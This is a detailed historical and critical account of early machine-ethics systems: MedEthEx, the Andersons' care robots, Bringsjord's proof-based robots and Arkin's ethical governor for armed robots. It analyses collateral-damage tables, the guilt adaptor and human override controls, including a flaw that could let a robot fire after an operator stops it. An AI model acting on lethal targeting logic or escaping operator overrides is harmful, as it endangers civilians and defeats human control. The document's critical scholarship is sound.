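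The team reported that the rule, learned from four cases, also gave the right answer in the other 14. The dilemma has only 18 possible cases because the scoring distinguishes two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of benefit. Wallach, who put the number at 16, called this "a very confined ethical universe". An ethicist could fill in all 18 answers by hand in an afternoon, so MedEthEx hardly needed machine learning. It is more interesting as a demonstration that a program can learn a readable rule from a few verdicts, and so combine some strengths of top-down and bottom-up designs.

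Anderson and colleagues also thought the rule supported Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good, because under it any harm justifies a challenge, while a loss of benefit must be large. This claim is weaker than it looks, because the cancer patient stood to suffer harm as well as lose a benefit, and the program dropped the condition about benefit to restrict as few duties as possible. The other cases agreed with the result, but the verdicts on them came from a book by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the team's own ethicist.

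A more general problem is that the program can learn only where ethicists agree. The team chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than in other fields. Even so, MedEthEx leaves out justice, the fourth standard duty of medical ethics, and the team did not yet know how far bioethicists would agree about cases involving it. What experts agree on also changes over time. The weight on autonomy reflects what the team called a recent shift away from paternalism, so doctors of an earlier generation might have trained the program to override the religious patient.

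The Andersons replied that the rule can be revised whenever a new case contradicts it, and that an adviser can pass a disputed question to its human user. They later held that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes many of the decisions people would most like help with.

MedEthEx only gives advice. The team expected the public to accept an adviser more readily than a machine that acts on its own ethical judgement, because people would still make the decision. The adviser was also a first step towards machines that follow ethical principles themselves. *From Asimov’s laws to real world challenges* raises the concern that clinicians may come to rely on such a machine's advice and give up their own responsibility. Nobody knows whether MedEthEx would have had that effect, because its designers never tested it with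 users in a real setting, as Nallur notes. The idea of a medical adviser has lasted. In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues describe a later algorithm from Munich that advises on a wider range of dilemmas.

### From an adviser to a robot

The Andersons later put a learned principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao finds a patient who is due to take medicine, brings the medicine, gives a spoken reminder and can e-mail an overseer, usually a doctor. It has to balance the same three duties, because reminding too often or reporting too soon fails to respect the patient's autonomy.

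The doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to develop. The doctor also enters the drug's greatest benefit and how long it would take for that benefit to be lost. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far each duty is satisfied or violated, and it recalculates as time passes. It reminds the patient once reminding ranks above waiting under its principle. It contacts the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. A drug needed within the hour should therefore produce an earlier reminder than one that can wait until evening.

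The Andersons believed this was the first robot to use an ethical principle to decide what to do, which would make it a very small working example of Moor's explicit ethical agent. They reported no trial with patients. Under their published principle, the robot should challenge a decision whenever it would otherwise fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. The principle makes no exception for a fully autonomous refusal, and the doctor's figures include nothing about the patient's reasons. Taken literally, it would have Nao pester the religious patient whose refusal MedEthEx accepts, and then report him. The doctor could still respect his wishes, so the damage would probably be slight. But the case suggests that a principle that works for an adviser needs rechecking when it is used in a robot with different information.

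EthEl, short for "ethical elder care robot", was the Andersons' plan for a fuller version. They imagined it spending a day in a care home. When its batteries are charged, its duty to do good outweighs its duty to maintain itself, so it offers residents drinks and takes messages. If a resident in distress asks for a nurse, the duty to prevent harm takes priority and EthEl fetches one. When its batteries run low and nobody needs help, it returns to the charger. The duties choose the robot's tasks as well as vetoing bad ones, so EthEl would not have the governor's difficulty with harm through inaction. The Andersons acknowledged that it would need a more complicated principle than Nao's.

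They also argued that the work mattered beyond the care of individual patients. If people suspected that intelligent robots could behave unethically, they might reject autonomous robots altogether, which could threaten the future of AI. Weld and Etzioni had made a similar argument about softbots. But a reassuring principle could persuade people to accept a robot even if the principle didn't work, so the argument is a reason to test such robots before the public comes to trust them.

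### Letting robots do only what they can prove permissible

Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute wanted more certainty than a rule learned from examples can give. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. Besides the usual "and", "or" and "not", the logic has symbols for what an agent ought to do and what it brings about. Nallur counts this as the first rule-based ethical governor.

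People first choose an ethical code, and specialists translate it into formulas. They add formulas for general facts, such as the order of moments in time, and local ones, such as the hospital's floor plan. Before the robot takes a significant action, software tries to prove from these formulas that the action is permissible. If the software cannot settle the question, the robot suspends its behaviour and consults human overseers, who have their own software for inspecting the reasoning. As with a governor's veto, doing nothing can also cause harm, for example to a patient waiting for pain relief.

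The researchers preferred proof to testing because a robot that has behaved well in a thousand trials may still misbehave in the next one, whereas a valid proof guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true. They wanted proofs that people can follow and that software can explain in plain English, so that overseers can see why a robot is allowed to act.

Their example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover, and robot R2 looks after one in severe pain who needs a very costly drug. R1 could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise die, and R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. The robots could be given any of four ethical codes. J orders R1 to end the life support, and J\* adds an order to R2 to delay the drug. O forbids R2 to delay the drug, and O\* adds an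 order to R1 to keep the life support running.

The paper rates the outcome in which both patients receive care as best. It is bad if only the drug is late, much worse if only the life support is ended by R1, and worst if both happen. The paper also assumes that the robots always fulfil their strictest obligations. The overseers then use the software to check, for each code, whether the best outcome provably follows. It follows only from O\*, because O guarantees the pain relief but leaves open what R1 will do.

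The proof is correct but establishes rather little, because the moral judgement was already written into the ratings. If outcomes were rated by the number of lives saved, R1's killing would come top, and the same software would favour a code that ordered it. The example also shows overseers comparing codes in advance, not a robot checking its own actions during a shift. However, a working version of the example had been built, and the paper explained how readers could check it with ordinary theorem-proving software.

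They left the choice of ethical theory to human overseers and expressed no preference themselves, because their aim was to supply the technology for implementing whichever theory was chosen. Overseers could even combine theories, with a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a strict duty against mercy killing. This is reasonable for a hospital with a responsible ethics board, since few people would want programmers to settle such questions. But the system guarantees only that the robot will follow its ethical code, even if that code is cruel.

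The authors themselves named three problems. One is that people sometimes fail in their duties, and a robot has to work with them anyway. They illustrated it with a puzzle from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Let $s$ mean that Jones performs life-saving surgery and $t$ that he tells the patient he will, and read $\bigcirc$ as "it ought to be that":

1. $\bigcirc s$: Jones ought to operate.
2. $\bigcirc(s \rightarrow t)$: it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient.
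3. $\neg s \rightarrow \bigcirc\neg t$: if he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. $\neg s$: he doesn't operate.

All four could easily be true in a real hospital. But in standard deontic logic, lines 1 and 2 give $\bigcirc t$, so Jones ought to tell the patient, and lines 3 and 4 give $\bigcirc\neg t$, so he ought not to. The logic forbids contradictory obligations, so the four lines together produce a contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot could "prove" any action permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues replied that other deontic logics can handle such cases and that they were working to adapt and automate them.

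Speed is another problem, since richer logics make proofs slower to find. The authors left out Asimov's First Law because even that needs a more expressive logic than the one in the hospital example. They estimated that a realistic system would need no more than about four million formulas, and argued that software could already reason over sets of that size fast enough. The method also cannot help where people cannot formulate an ethical code. For such cases, they recommended that engineers not build robots for life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can state the governing principles clearly. Unlike the Andersons' argument about public acceptance, this recommendation would keep some robots out of use.

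### Errors in the description of the case

Neither method includes a way to check the machine's facts. In MedEthEx, one point on the autonomy score can decide whether a doctor accepts a refusal that will probably kill the patient. That point depends on someone's opinion of whether the patient's belief is a settled conviction or the effect of fear. The user answers questions that help with the scoring, but the program has no way to check the answers.

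Anderson and colleagues replied that obtaining the necessary data is a problem for AI in general, and that an adviser can at least get it from people. They also defended JEREMY by arguing that a person needs the same information to follow the theory. This is a fair answer for a program on a doctor's desk, but a robot alone in a patient's room has to obtain at least some of the facts itself. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs complained in 2012 that the field had still not tackled the problem directly. He argued that an ethical robot must also be able to infer what the people it works with believe and intend, and to solve the frame problem in moral situations, which roughly means working out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged.

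The difficulty is greater for Bringsjord's robots, because the method's main attraction was certainty. Suppose a loose sensor leads R1 to conclude that its patient has died. R1 might then produce a valid proof that it may switch off the life support. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged three problems, none of which concerns perception. They could reply that an investigator can find the false premise in a written proof, which is a real advantage over a system that cannot explain itself. But the hospital would still need to know beforehand how often the sensors fail, and it could learn that only by testing them on many cases, which is the kind of evidence Bringsjord and colleagues had called unreliable.

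## 2006–2012: Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots

Unlike Bringsjord and his colleagues, who let hospitals choose an ethical code for their robots, Arkin worked on war, where states had already agreed on one. In 2006 he proposed a project on armed robots to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the project had been "a hard sell" and that the grant was far smaller than any he had received from the Defense Department before. The money covered part of his own time and that of three graduate students and an undergraduate.

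The opinion survey took up the first year. According to Arkin's final report, 56% of participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, 66% wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. Arkin believed that armies would eventually deploy lethal autonomous robots because the pace of battle kept rising, so he spent the rest of the project on how to make them refuse unethical orders.

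Arkin published his first full design in 2007, in a 117-page technical report. Its list of "daunting problems" still to solve began with turning international law into rules that a machine can apply in real time. Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (both quoted in Schneier's 2008 blog post, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*).

Arkin and Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, list four components. The ethical governor checks an attack just before the robot carries it out. Ethical behavioural control builds the rules into the software that proposes attacks. The ethical adaptor takes weapons away from the robot after an attack goes wrong. The responsibility advisor deals with the people who send the robot out and may want to overrule it. Arkin's final report describes prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor, but not of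 ethical behavioural control.

### The formal condition and behavioural control

The design starts by dividing up everything the robot could do. Let $P$ be the set of all its possible responses. Some of these are lethal, and the laws of war and rules of engagement divide the lethal ones into an ethical set, $P_{l\text{-}ethical}$, and an unethical set, $P_{l\text{-}unethical}$. For every response $\rho$ that the robot actually carries out, the design requires that

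$$\rho \notin P_{l\text{-}unethical}$$

If the control software proposes a lethal response from the unethical set, the governor must replace it with the null response, ø, so the robot does not fire. A robot that never fires meets the condition. So does a robot that harms people without using its weapons, for example by blocking the road to a hospital, because the condition covers only lethal responses.

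Behavioural control would apply the same condition earlier. Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) explains that Arkin described all possible lethal behaviours and then applied constraints to them. For example, the routine for attacking vehicles could include the borders of the permitted zone, so that it never proposed an attack outside them. The governor would still be useful as a second check, since two routines that are acceptable separately might produce an unacceptable result together.

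In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) tested the governor without this earlier protection. They set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. They said a robot for real use would probably also have behavioural control.

### What a constraint contains

The governor's rules are a set of records called constraints. The paper prints one of them, the rule that protects cultural property:

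| Field | Purpose | Cultural-property rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Whether the rule forbids or obliges | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether it applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A label for people to read | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The law or order in words | Cultural property is protected from attack, including buildings for religion, art and science |
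| Classification | Groups rules so that the software can order them | (not filled in) |
| Logical form | When the rule applies | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" here means the software has identified the target as an enemy. The origin and the two descriptions do not affect the decision, but the governor uses them to show an operator why it stopped an attack.

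The design stores the laws of war in long-term memory, and changing them requires special permission from two people. It stores the rules of engagement in short-term memory because they change with each mission. The prototype used propositional logic, in which each statement is either true or false and rules join statements with words such as "and".

This logic is simple only because other software has already handled the harder problems, such as deciding whether a target is "within proximity" of a landmark. Someone has to choose a distance for that decision, because the constraint doesn't specify one. Increasing it from fifty metres to a kilometre could extend the rule's protection from little more than the mourners at a grave to most of a small town.

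### How the governor reaches a decision

Each time the control software proposes an attack, the governor first generates a new set of logical statements from the sensor data, the details of the target, the proposed attack and the mission map. The statements can include "the target is within a kill zone" (an area where the mission's orders allow attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". The governor posts them on a "blackboard", a shared store that its other components read.

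A second part of the governor fetches all the active constraints and compares them with the statements. Before this procedure can start, somebody must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and there must be a military need for the attack. The robot may then fire only if the proposal passes four tests in order:

1. **Identification.** The software must be sufficiently certain that the target is what it appears to be. Commanders set the required level of certainty before the mission.
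2. **Prohibitions.** Every active prohibition must be false. A single true one stops the attack.
3. **Obligations.** At least one active obligation must be true. If nothing in the orders requires the attack, the robot does not fire, even though no rule forbids it.
4. **Proportionality.** The governor must find a way to carry out the attack that keeps the damage to civilians and their property within a set limit.

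If the proposal violates a prohibition or does not meet an obligation, the governor sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the gateway between the control software and the weapons. In the prototype, the robot then carried on with its mission. The governor also sends the robot's planner a list of the unsatisfied constraints, so that the planner or a human commander can find another course of action. If the proposal failed because the target has surrendered or been wounded, the procedure instead reclassifies the target as a noncombatant and sends friendly troops a request to take the person prisoner.

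As printed in 2009, the procedure went straight from the proportionality search to firing, although according to the accompanying text, a failed search also stops the attack. Arkin and colleagues added the missing check when they reprinted the procedure in their later paper.

Mistakes in the rules have very different effects in the second and third tests. If an officer forgets to enter an obligation, the robot leaves a target alone, but if the officer forgets a prohibition, the robot may attack something the law protects. The prohibitions therefore need much more careful checking. They are also harder to list completely, because they have to cover everything in the area that might need protection.

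The obligation test is unusual, since soldiers may generally attack a lawful target without an order that names it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argued in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission alone was not enough for a robot. If every attack must follow from a written obligation, investigators can trace it back to the person who approved that obligation. But the test restrains the robot only if the obligations are narrow, and one used in the simulations, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", applies to every enemy convoy.

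### How much civilian harm the governor allows

For the last test, the governor must estimate how much harm an attack would do and compare it with the value of the target. Arkin and his colleagues based this test on the philosopher Michael Walzer's "principle of double intention." The older principle of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but doesn't intend, if they are not disproportionate. Walzer added that the attacker must try to reduce them.

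The governor starts its search with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. For each point from which the robot could successfully release that weapon, the governor checks the prohibitions again and adds up the expected "carnage", meaning damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemies and friendly troops. It keeps the point with the lowest total. If that total is too high, or if every point breaks a prohibition, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the governor suppresses the attack.

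This procedure does less to protect civilians than Walzer's principle requires. As printed, it stops at the first weapon that keeps the harm within the limit. If a powerful bomb would probably kill one civilian and the limit allows that, the governor doesn't check whether a smaller weapon would kill none. The smaller weapon might also fail to destroy the target, so the right choice isn't always obvious, but the procedure doesn't compare the two. Designers could fix this by having the governor check all the weapons before choosing one.

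The limit itself comes from a table that sets the tolerated collateral damage, or incidental harm to civilians and their property, against military necessity. Here necessity means the importance of destroying the target, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage the governor tolerates |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

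Arkin and colleagues stated that the values were purely hypothetical, so it would be unfair to treat them as a proposal for real attacks, but the form of the table is still open to criticism. At level 5 it sets no limit, because "high" has no upper bound, and only the separate prohibitions could then stop an attack. Under the law of proportionality, civilian harm can be excessive however valuable the target is.

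The table also leaves the hardest judgements to people, who must decide how important a target is and how many deaths count as "low" damage. The governor then only looks up the answer. This could be an advantage, because officers would have to make those decisions calmly and in writing before the mission. But a number chosen in advance cannot reflect what happens during the mission. A convoy on its way to an attack, for example, may be an important target but lose nearly all its importance once its crews abandon it.

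### The cemetery and the convoy

The team tried out the governor in MissionLab, its own software for planning and simulating robot missions. In both published scenarios, an uncrewed aircraft follows a set route and may attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. The area has no important targets, so the team set military necessity relatively low, at level 2 in the table.

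In the first scenario, the funeral, the control software proposes an attack and the governor generates four relevant statements: the target is inside a kill zone, has been identified, is a group of soldiers, and is near a cultural landmark. The identification and the nearby landmark together trigger the cultural-property prohibition, so the governor suppresses the attack before checking obligations or damage.

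The scenario was based on a real event. In September 2006, the Associated Press reported that the American military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor therefore reached the same decision as the people involved. This is some evidence that it was coded correctly, but it does not support the idea that a robot would show more restraint than soldiers.

In the second scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies, but the obligation to engage enemy convoys does, so the governor starts the proportionality search. It rejects one release point because the bomb would damage the hospital, which the laws of war protect. It also rejects any point that would damage the flats, because the harm would be too great for a target of this importance.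 It then finds a point that spares both buildings and permits the attack, even though the people in the taxi may die.

The paper describes the military necessity in this scenario as "moderate", although the set-up had called it low. If "moderate" means level 2 on the five-point scale, the table allows only low collateral damage, so a possible death in the taxi has to count as low. If it means level 3, medium damage is also acceptable and the taxi might fall into either category. At level 1 the table allows no collateral damage and would have forbidden the attack, so the safety of the people in the taxi depends on a single step of the scale.

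The paper also does not define "low" by a number of people. The scenario only suggests that the category includes a taxi with somebody in it and excludes a crowded block of flats. Ten people at a bus stop would fall in between, and officers in different armies could easily classify them differently.

The governor also protected the hospital and the cemetery differently. It suppressed the attack on the soldiers at the funeral because they were near the cemetery, but when the convoy was close to a hospital, it only prevented damage to the hospital itself. If the programmers had written the hospital rule like the cemetery rule, the governor would presumably have suppressed this attack too, and the taxi would have been safe. Neither version is obviously a mistake, but the choice decided the outcome. The programmers had to make it because the law says that hospitals must be respected and protected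 but doesn't specify a distance.

### What the simulations could test

The two scenarios showed that the parts of the governor worked together. The governor applied the tests in the intended order, stopped a forbidden attack, changed the release point in another attack and recorded its reasons. Showing that the parts worked together was a reasonable aim for a first prototype, and the paper claimed to evaluate only feasibility.

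However, the same people wrote the rules, drew the map and chose the situations. The simulator also had exact data on which figures were soldiers and where the hospital was. Two successes under those conditions can't be used to estimate how often the governor would permit an unlawful attack, or suppress a lawful one, in situations its designers had not prepared. They also don't show how it would compare with a trained crew, because no crew took part and the governor was compared instead with software that attacked every enemy it saw.

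MissionLab can also run physical robots, according to Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, so tests on real machines would have been possible in principle. But they would have required software that could recognise a soldier, and the designers had assumed that capability instead of building it.

In their 2009 paper, Arkin's group called accurate identification of targets "a major assumption of this research". They expected faster computers, more sensors and shared data from many viewpoints to make it possible eventually. In their design, the perception software assigns each target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a measure of certainty. If the certainty is below the commander's threshold, the robot can move closer or use other tactics to find out more.

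The threshold protects civilians only if the software's certainty is accurate. Suppose the software is right 99% of the time about soldiers and civilians alike, and it observes 1,000 people, of whom 10 are soldiers. It will recognise about 10 soldiers but also mistake about 10 of the 990 civilians for soldiers, so half of the people it labels as soldiers will be civilians. A good measure of certainty would take into account the proportion of soldiers among the people in the area, but in a war that proportion is often unknown and can change within hours.

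This weakness is more serious than the vague table or the incomplete weapon search, because designers can correct those by editing the governor, but no rule in it can make up for a wrong identification.

### The ethical adaptor and its guilt value

The adaptor deals with attacks that turn out worse than the governor predicted. After each attack, the robot uses its sensors and reports from troops on the ground to estimate the damage it actually did. For each kind of damage $i$, let $\hat d_i$ be the amount the governor predicted, $d_i$ the amount observed and $t_i$ a tolerance. The adaptor raises the guilt value if

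$$d_i - \hat d_i > t_i$$

To decide how much to add, the group adapted a formula from two psychologists, Smits and De Boeck, who had used it to calculate how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. In the robot, it gives an amount of guilt for situation $j$:

$$\text{Guilt}_j = a_j(\beta_j - \theta), \qquad \beta_j = \sum_k \sigma_k \beta_{jk} + \tau$$

Here $\beta_{jk}$ measures one kind of harm and $\sigma_k$ is its weight. Each robot has its own threshold $\theta$, and $\tau$ is an amount from the operator, for example as criticism. The factor $a_j$ reduces guilt on important missions. It is 1 when military necessity is low, 0.75 when medium and 0.5 when high.

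In the simulated test, an uncrewed helicopter on a mission of medium necessity attacked an enemy unit with a powerful bomb. The robot had predicted no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings, but the bomb killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a civilian building. The adaptor's calculation was as follows:

| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
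| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what necessity allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what necessity allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

Multiplying the total of 77 by 0.75 gave a guilt value of 57.75 out of 100. (The example left out $\theta$ and $\tau$.) This exceeded the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor disabled them. The helicopter then attacked a second target with missiles and killed more noncombatants than predicted. Its guilt value reached the maximum, and the adaptor disabled every weapon.

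At that point, the adaptor makes the set of ethical lethal responses empty:

$$\text{if } V_{guilt} > Max_{guilt}, \text{ then } P_{l\text{-}ethical} = \varnothing$$

The guilt value cannot fall during a mission. The robot may continue with tasks such as reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until people review its performance or an operator overrides the adaptor and takes responsibility for doing so.

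Arkin and colleagues described all these numbers as arbitrary placeholders, but the sum still shows how the design assigned guilt. The two deaths in themselves added only 2 of the 77 points, while the damaged building added 25. Almost all of the guilt came from the last two rows, where the figure of 1 means that damage was one level higher than predicted (low instead of none). According to their labels, those rows should count only harm beyond what military necessity allows. But if medium necessity corresponds to level 3 in the governor's table, low collateral damage was acceptable, and the robot built up guilt over an attack that the governor would have permitted even with a correct prediction.

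The adaptor mainly measures how wrong the robot's prediction was. If the governor predicts that the people in the taxi will die and they do, the guilt value does not rise unless somebody criticises the robot. This is a sensible way to handle faulty predictions, because a robot that keeps underestimating the damage from its bombs should stop using them. But the name "guilt" is misleading, since most people would say that guilt should depend on the deaths.

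Taking away the most destructive weapons first does not guarantee less harm. In the group's test, more noncombatants died after the adaptor disabled the bombs. A weaker weapon may also need several shots to destroy the target. Only the final stage, when the robot loses all its weapons, reliably prevents further deaths from its attacks. The weights would also have to change before any real use. A single friendly casualty disarms the robot immediately, while a noncombatant death in itself adds one point before scaling, which is odd for a system meant to protect noncombatants.

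The group defended the adaptor as better than having no such mechanism. This seems fair, since at worst it leaves the robot with fewer weapons, although commanders might rely on it and deploy the robot more freely. The group also planned, but had not built, a way for the robot to learn new prohibitions from the review after each mission. This might have prevented repeated mistakes.

In Arkin's survey, 49% of participants thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot and 59% thought the same of sympathy, while 75% opposed anger. Arkin's group had no usable model of compassion, but argued that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war already shows it, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. This stretches the meaning of compassion, which a soldier shows when he spares a frightened enemy he could lawfully shoot. A robot following a rule that the enemy "must be engaged"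 could not do that.

### The responsibility advisor

The advisor was Arkin's answer to the responsibility gap, the claim that for some acts of autonomous machines no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that this made fully autonomous weapons unethical, since it would be unjust to blame a commander for a war crime that a robot had chosen to commit. Arkin and colleagues replied that the problem can be solved if people explicitly accept responsibility at each stage, including writing the rules and translating them into code. They also ruled out learning during a mission, so that the robot would keep the rules the operator had approved.

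Before a mission, the prototype takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, and the advisor checks them against a database.
2. The operator chooses from a list of missions that a superior has already approved.
3. The advisor presents each obligation in plain language, followed by related cases from the news, and the operator has to accept them one at a time.
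4. It presents any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

To test this, an experimenter played the part of an inexperienced user. For a mission based on the Taliban funeral, the advisor correctly showed that the robot must fire on enemy targets, but not near cultural property. Another mission was based on a video of an American Apache helicopter crew who shot three men planting a bomb and were then told to kill the wounded one. For this mission, the advisor displayed the operator's duties towards prisoners under the laws of war. The test showed that the advisor displayed the right text. The more important question is whether such advice makes users follow the law more closely, and the group had further experiments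 under way to find out.

There are reasons to doubt that it would. An operator under pressure may accept a list of obligations without reading it, as people often do with software terms. Typing a name also doesn't help the operator foresee what the robot will do. If the perception software mistakes a school bus for an army lorry, reading every rule carefully would not have warned the operator. Sparrow could say that the advisor identifies somebody to blame without making the blame fairer.

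But he would be underrating the record. After an unlawful attack, people often dispute what the orders were and who knew about them. An investigator could use the advisor's record to see which obligations an officer had approved, and the officer could not claim ignorance of them. That would make it easier to assign responsibility for a bad order or for a decision to use the robot in an unsuitable place. The record would help much less with accidents that nobody could have predicted.

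### Who may overrule the governor

The advisor also controls overrides, which let people reverse the governor's decision. An operator who thinks the robot is about to attack the wrong target can stop it immediately, without giving a reason. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that this is like "a big red button".

Overriding a refusal to fire takes much longer. The advisor shows the operator each prohibition that the attack would break, with an explanation, and the operator has to acknowledge every one. Two people must then authorise the attack separately, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The system sends a report to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. From then on, the group regards the machine as an extension of the soldiers who control it rather than an autonomous robot, and the soldiers take full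 responsibility.

The justification again comes from Walzer, who thought that a leader facing an imminent catastrophe might have to break the laws of war and accept the guilt for it. Arkin and his colleagues wanted to reserve that decision for people. They were uneasy about allowing this kind of override at all, and wrote that it might be wise to leave it out, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing". Leaving it out would give better protection against a commander who wants to commit a crime, but would not help civilians if the governor had already permitted an attack by mistake. They would then depend on somebody pressing the red button in time.

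In the formal design, a single variable determines whether the robot may fire. The final value is

$$\text{permission to fire} = \text{governor} \oplus \text{override}$$

where ⊕ means "one or the other, but not both". If the governor permits an attack and the operator uses the override, the robot cannot fire. If the governor forbids it and the operators use the override, the robot can.

Taken literally, the formula has a dangerous flaw. Suppose the governor permits an attack on a convoy and the operator uses the override to stop it. The convoy then pulls up beside a mosque, and the governor changes its decision to "forbid". If the override is still on, the two now differ and the formula permits the robot to fire. The rule that two people must authorise an attack should prevent this if the software applies it again whenever the governor changes its decision. It would be simpler to have two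 separate controls, one of which can only stop the robot.

### The Defense Department's response

In September 2009, Arkin reported to the Army that he had met all the project's goals. His report lists 26 talks, including one to an Army Science Board study of armed ground robots, so some military planners had at least heard about the work. The report's cover page carries a disclaimer that its views are not official Army policy.

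When Communications of the ACM asked Arkin whether the Defense Department intended to use the architecture, he said the magazine would have to ask the department, since a researcher hands in a project and gets "little or no feedback". Officials were still talking to him, which he thought might mean they wanted the research to continue.

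## 2007–2017: would governed weapons reduce harm or increase it?

Arkin had tried his governor only in a simulator, but he designed it because of what soldiers do in real wars. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives the argument in full. It has five steps:

1. Wars will continue, and armies will eventually use autonomous robots to fight them.
2. Soldiers regularly commit war crimes, even when they have had training in the laws of war.
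3. Many of these crimes come from fear, anger or a wish for revenge. A robot need not have these emotions, and it does not have to protect itself.
4. Robots will eventually have better sensors than soldiers and will combine information faster.
5. Robots that software holds to the laws of war could therefore obey those laws better than soldiers do, and fewer civilians would die.

Arkin was convinced that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers, though he did not expect them to be perfect. He wrote that it was too early to tell whether his own attempt would succeed.

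Arkin claims that wars will continue, and quotes Kant, Einstein and Freud in support. He then deals mainly with how armies behave once a war has begun, not with why it began. But even if people will always fight wars, the number and length of those wars can change. An argument that robots would fight a given war more cleanly does not apply to a war that happens only because robots are available.

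### What a robot would lack

Arkin's most persuasive point is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. When a car fails to slow down at a checkpoint, a soldier has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or just missed the sign, and he may die if he wrongly holds his fire. A robot could wait, because the army would lose only a machine.

A remote-controlled robot could also wait, since its operator is safe too. This argument therefore supports taking people out of the vehicle, but autonomy needs a further defence. Arkin cites the historian Joanna Bourke on how technology lets soldiers keep an emotional distance from the people they kill, and he mentions reports of abuses by the crews of remotely piloted aircraft. But his statistics come from troops on the ground, so they do not show how an autonomous aircraft would compare with a remotely piloted one.

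Arkin also hoped that robots would avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress notice only the information that fits what they already believe. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they thought was diving to attack them. The ship's computers correctly showed that it was climbing. The case illustrates the problem well, but Arkin chose it because people made the mistake, so it provides little evidence of how often a machine would make other mistakes.

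Another proposed benefit is that robots could watch the soldiers they work with and report any crimes, which might well deter some soldiers from committing them. An unarmed robot, or a camera on each soldier's helmet, would also work.

Arkin lists the explanations other writers have given for war crimes. Some are states of mind, such as frustration, pleasure in killing and a desire for revenge after heavy losses, and a robot would have none of them. Others are organisational, such as unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure to produce a high body count. These could persist because a robot would receive its orders from the same officers. A colonel who wanted a high body count could write very broad obligations for the governor, and civilians could die as a result even if nobody was angry.

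### The survey of troops in Iraq

For evidence about soldiers, Arkin relied mainly on a survey by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV). *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) describes how the team, led by Colonel Carl Castro of the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, went to Iraq between August and October 2006. It surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and held focus groups. Commanders in Iraq had asked it to include questions about ethics for the first time because they wanted to improve training.

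About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low levels. Arkin adds that 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Most of the separate figures below also come from his article, but the two on torture come from the Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine.

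| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would allow torture to get important information from insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
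| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

People tend to understate their own misconduct, so the true figure for mistreatment may be higher than 10%. But officials told the Associated Press that they had chosen the units exposed to the most combat (Jelinek, 2007, *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*). The survey's percentages are therefore probably too high for the whole American force in Iraq, though they may be about right for the units that robots would be most likely to replace.

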